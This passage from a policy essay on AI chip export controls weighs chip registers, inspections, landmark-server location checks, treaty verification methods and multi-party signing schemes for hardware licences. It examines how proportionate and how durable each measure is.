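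Aarne and Petrie would put these older chips on the register too, and watch for owners who stockpile them in undeclared buildings. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of add-on guarantee processor for existing chips in less than two years. Countries that had signed a treaty could require owners to install it, but smugglers wouldn't install it.

### How much time could control buy?

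Supporters reply that the strongest models will still come from the largest clusters, because the methods that let a small group match last year's model also let a company with 100,000 chips build a stronger one. Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals would probably get small amounts of unregistered compute, but think a register could still cover the most powerful models.

Control over compute could create a delay between when a leading developer discovers that a model can do something dangerous and when many others can do it. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". A company limited to 757 H100s would take about 3.4 years to match the 32,000-chip model on its own if compute needs fell threefold a year, or 2.1 years if they fell sixfold. An open-weight release would cut the delay to months.

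How much the delay helps depends on the danger. Military advantage is relative, so a state that stays two years ahead of its rival benefits even if the rival eventually gets the same capabilities. But a model that can help someone make a virus will be just as dangerous in three years, when far more people can train one. Delaying that kind of misuse helps only if others use the time to prepare for it. Four months might be enough for software companies to repair flaws that a new model had found, but not to develop, test and stockpile a vaccine.

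## Could narrower or less intrusive measures do the same work?

Even people who want to delay a dangerous capability may object to a control if a milder one would delay it just as long. Many courts judge such objections with a proportionality test. German courts developed the test, and courts in Canada, the European Union and elsewhere use versions of it when a government restricts a right. Judges ask whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the people affected. American courts mostly use other tests, though judges applying one of them, strict scrutiny, also consider whether less restrictive means are available.

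A less intrusive measure counts as an alternative only if it achieves the aim equally well. If inspections intruded less than location checks but missed half of the smuggled chips that the checks would find, they would not meet this test, and a court would have to weigh the checks' extra detection against their extra intrusion. The answer also depends on the aim, because a government that wants to find smuggled chips has more alternatives than one that wants to stop them from running.

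| Measure | What it can detect | Main cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Missing or dummy machines on the day | Inspectors' time and travel | The site and its equipment |
| Sworn statement | Little, though a lie can support a prosecution | Paperwork | Whatever the owner declares |
| Chip register | Gaps between chips sold and chips declared | Reporting every transfer | Who owns how many chips |
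| Rewards for informants | Schemes that insiders know about | Rewards, and checking false tips | Staff conduct, and the informant if the name leaks |
| Reporting by data centres | Restricted customers and unusual use | Checks on customers | Who rents chips, and how many |
| Monitoring outside the chip | Undeclared work, or a shipment's route | New equipment or investigators' time | Anything from power use to the data itself |

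### Inspectors or landmark servers

There may be too much smuggling for inspectors to handle alone. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That estimate is uncertain, as are the lower ones for 2024.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, Avellar (2026) examines measures that officials could introduce within about a year. Avellar considers inspections effective, but they take so much labour that they are better suited to high-risk exports than to routine checks. An auditor could instead direct a video tour of the data centre. That would cost less, but a dishonest owner could stage the tour or fake the video with AI.

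In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared inspections with timed location checks. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, timed checks are more cost-effective (which doesn't mean they are always cheaper), and the best system would probably add a small number of inspections to them.

A network of landmark servers costs roughly the same however many chips reply to it, so it compares better with inspections as the number of sites grows. As an invented example, suppose an inspection costs $10,000 and each site needs four a year. Inspecting 1,000 sites would cost $40 million. A landmark network at the top of the later IAPS estimate would cost $12.5 million, and 500 follow-up inspections would bring the total to $17.5 million. For 100 sites, quarterly inspections without a network would cost $4 million, possibly less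 than the network. But an owner could move chips the day after an inspection and have three months before the next one, whereas a timed check can run every day.

Timed checks don't work while a chip is switched off in a crate or warehouse, as Avellar points out. Investigators can instead follow a suspicious shipment with a hidden tracker. The trade site I-Connect007 cites five people in the server supply chain who knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments. The trackers were usually in the packaging, though in one 2024 case they were inside the servers. Dell said it was unaware of any government initiative to place them. Hidden trackers affect far fewer owners than a check on every chip, but because they are secret, an innocent owner has no chance to object.

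### Paper trails and people who talk

Sworn statements cost little and don't require buyers to disclose much, but a smuggler will lie in them. Avellar suggests comparing a buyer's declared purpose with public records of its business. If a furniture importer with two employees ordered 500 chips for medical research, the exporter should ask more questions. Software can also search company records for hidden owners. These checks happen before the sale, so they can't show where the chips are a year later.

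A register would link the original sale of chips to later transfers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft wording for a rule that would require companies to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. CNAS thinks BIS could introduce the rule under its existing powers. If the hypothetical Selat Compute in Johor secretly sold 500 of its 4,000 H100s, the register would still list all 4,000 at Selat, and an inspector who counted 3,500 would know that 500 were missing. Without inspections or location checks, the false entry could go unnoticed for years.

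Informants can reveal a smuggling scheme even when its paperwork is perfect. CNAS recommends rewarding them and notes in its 2025 summary that estimated profits from three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. A reward would work best against schemes that need many people. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent with 20 people but only 14 per cent with three. If a reward doubled each person's chance, those figures would rise to 88 and 27 per cent. The real chances could be much lower, because smugglers would choose loyal partners.

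### Watching the machines from outside

Verifying a treaty is harder than finding smuggled chips, because inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares six ways to do this, which it calls layers:

- security features in the chips could record their work for confidential analysis;
- network taps could copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work;
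- sensors such as power meters could show how hard the chips were working, while separate trusted computers reran samples of the declared jobs;
- staff could report violations through a protected whistleblower programme;
- inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies;
- national intelligence agencies could search for hidden chips and data centres.

Suppose Selat reported that 1,000 H100s had been idle for a month. Each can draw up to about 700 watts, so a meter reading of 700 kilowatts for those machines would contradict the report, though it would not show what the chips had been doing.

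Equipment outside the chip has a practical advantage because owners could add some versions to machines they already have. It isn't necessarily less intrusive, though, since a network tap handles the customer's data and rerunning a job requires the code. Both methods therefore need strict limits on what leaves the monitoring equipment. Better lie detectors might help inspectors conduct interviews, but they would also be easy to abuse.

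The paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, argues that each layer could eventually verify compliance alone and that several together would catch violations that one missed. If three methods each missed 30 per cent of violations for unrelated reasons, only 2.7 per cent would escape all three. More would escape if a single trick, such as hiding an entire data centre, could defeat more than one method. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. The technical methods need much more research before they could withstand such a state.

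### Milder than what?

Critics of chip tracking often prefer to monitor who acquires chips and how they use them. Joseph Hoefer, writing for Tech Policy Press, recommends this approach for advanced chips, arguing that tracking would burden honest companies while smugglers continued to hide behind resellers. Monitoring buyers and uses would catch some things that a location check can't, such as a restricted company renting chips in Singapore. But information about how customers use their chips is usually more sensitive than the country the chips are in, so this alternative isn't clearly less intrusive.

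Supporters of location checks on chips compare them with export bans. The rebuilding.tech policy paper *conditional export controls on ai chips* notes that the American rules of January 2025 placed some restriction on all but 18 countries. It argues that a blanket ban, to be effective, has to cover both the target country and every country suspected of helping smugglers. A location check is milder than such a ban only if Washington relaxes the ban in return.

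A location check seems to pass the test if the aim is to find smuggled chips, because a register and inspections would probably miss more of them at the same cost. An operating licence fails for that aim, because a location check can find the chips without the power to disable them. If the government's aim is to make smuggled chips useless, however, no milder measure would work as well as a licence. Officials can make almost any control look necessary by defining its aim narrowly enough, so a court should ask why stopping the chips matters and whether prosecuting the sellers would achieve most of the same benefit.

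### Making a chip control narrower

A government could apply a chip-based control only to data-centre chips, as the Chip Security Act does, so that home computers are not covered. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a cap on cluster size might be a sufficient minimal rule for small-scale users of FlexHEG, hardware that supervises an AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure.

A location check can also store less data than it collects. A reply within 1 ms shows that the chip is less than 100 km of fibre from a landmark server, but the server doesn't have to keep the reply time. It could record only that the chip is outside China and delete the rest. CNAS recommends software that would let an owner prove this. If a chip failed the check, the regulator could then ask for its address. However, investigators would lose the history of reply times, which might have shown when the chip moved.

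Location checks and simple operating licences don't need a customer's code or data, so the law could forbid them from collecting either. Publishing the firmware would let outsiders check that they comply. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open. Attestation can show that a chip runs the published firmware, but not that its circuits match the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking the circuits against the design as an unsolved research problem.

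Nvidia would have to publish how its servers turn network delays into a location, not only the program on the customer's machine, before outsiders could test the result. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report based on The Register, says Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends signed measurements of these delays to Nvidia, but the user guide describes no timed check.

Independent auditors could examine the servers and the records. Avellar discusses having BIS accredit auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the chip's seller would have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on all exporters.

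An expiry clause in the law could end the power after, say, three years unless legislators renewed it, so the government would have to justify the control again. Under FlexHEG's proposed update deadline, by contrast, a missed update would stop the chip. For a restriction to expire inside the chip, the firmware would have to lift it on a set date unless the authorities renewed it. The chip would also need a clock that the owner couldn't set forward.

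### Notice before a shutdown

Officials can already cut off access quickly under existing export law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes the order as an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Although the order concerned models rather than chips, a department that issued operating licences for data centres could cut off access to one in the same way.

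A fairer procedure would require the regulator to give written reasons and let the chips run until an independent body had heard an appeal. In an emergency, the regulator could stop them for a few days, but a judge would have to approve any extension. An unanswered renewal application should count as approved.

The regulator could make part of this promise hard to break by issuing licences in advance. If each licence allowed 10²¹ operations and lasted 11.6 days at full speed, a reserve of 16 licences would keep a chip running for about six months. Selat's reserve for 4,000 chips would allow 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the revoked executive order's threshold of 10²⁶. But an owner with 32,000 chips could perform five runs of 10²⁶ operations before its reserve ran out, so long reserves suit small owners much better than large ones.

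### Three signatures out of five

Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set FlexHEG's rules. The chip's owner could set them alone, and might use the hardware to prove to a customer how much computing went into a model. A quorum of states, meaning a minimum number that have to agree, could also set them. States could require such agreement before any large new training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action, because one government could otherwise use a tool for checking compliance to punish others.

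Suppose Malaysia, Singapore, Japan, the United States and an international agency each hold a signing key for Selat's chips. The chips contain the five matching public keys and accept a new licence or rule only if at least three parties have signed it, so any of the ten possible groups of three can approve one.

If a licence needed signatures from any three of the five parties, the United States could not shut down Selat alone, because the other four could still provide them. The chips would also keep running if two parties lost their keys. A thief would need three keys to issue a false licence. If each key had a 10 per cent chance of being stolen over ten years, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 0.9 per cent. But if all five parties kept their keys in the same model of device, a flaw in that model could expose all five.

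The arrangement doesn't protect Malaysia from the other states. If Singapore, Japan and the United States refused to sign, or didn't answer, Malaysia and the agency could not renew the licences, and the chips in Johor would stop working. Requiring four signatures would make it harder to impose a new rule, but any two parties could then stop the chips by refusing to sign.

The chips could instead keep running unless three parties signed an order to stop. That would protect Selat if the parties responded late or not at all, but a smuggler could avoid the order by disconnecting his chips.

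The three-signature rule also has to cover firmware. If the manufacturer could sign an update alone, it could install a version that accepted one signature instead of three. The rule also doesn't guarantee fair decisions, however many signatures it requires, since three governments can agree to punish a university as easily as to stop a dangerous training run.

### Which safeguards could a later government withdraw?

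A safeguard is a technical guarantee if the people who made it can't easily undo it. By that standard, many safeguards that look technical are only promises. The software for a location check may be unable to disable a chip today, but whoever signs the chip's firmware could add that ability in an update. They could also remove a limit on what the firmware reports.

Some safeguards would be harder to withdraw. A regulator can't recall a licence already loaded onto an offline chip, or disclose an address it never collected. A rule that firmware needs three of five signatures would also hold if the public keys were built permanently into the circuit. A later government couldn't trigger FlexHEG's self-destruct circuit remotely. These guarantees depend on the hardware working as designed, and attackers with physical access may be able to defeat it.

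Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that such attackers might extract the keys used in location checks. They propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead, and re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. This could strengthen the regulator's guarantee but reduce privacy, because an owner presumably can't change a chip's fingerprint, whereas a manufacturer can replace a key.

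Limits on which chips and customers a control covers, expiry dates and rights of appeal are all legal promises, and an agency can change its own rules quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted small purchases. Holland & Knight explain that BIS removed this exemption in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the rule. Most buyers lost nothing, because BIS also removed the worldwide licence requirement that had made the exemption necessary, but neither change needed a vote in Congress.

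A company's assurance can be even weaker. Nvidia, for example, made its optional monitoring software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Limits set in an act of Congress would last longer than an agency rule or a company policy, though a later Congress could repeal them.

Owners who distrust future governments have good reason to want the most important limits built into the hardware. But such limits are hard to correct. If three of the five parties in the example came under the influence of one government, Selat's chips would keep accepting their signatures for as long as the chips worked.
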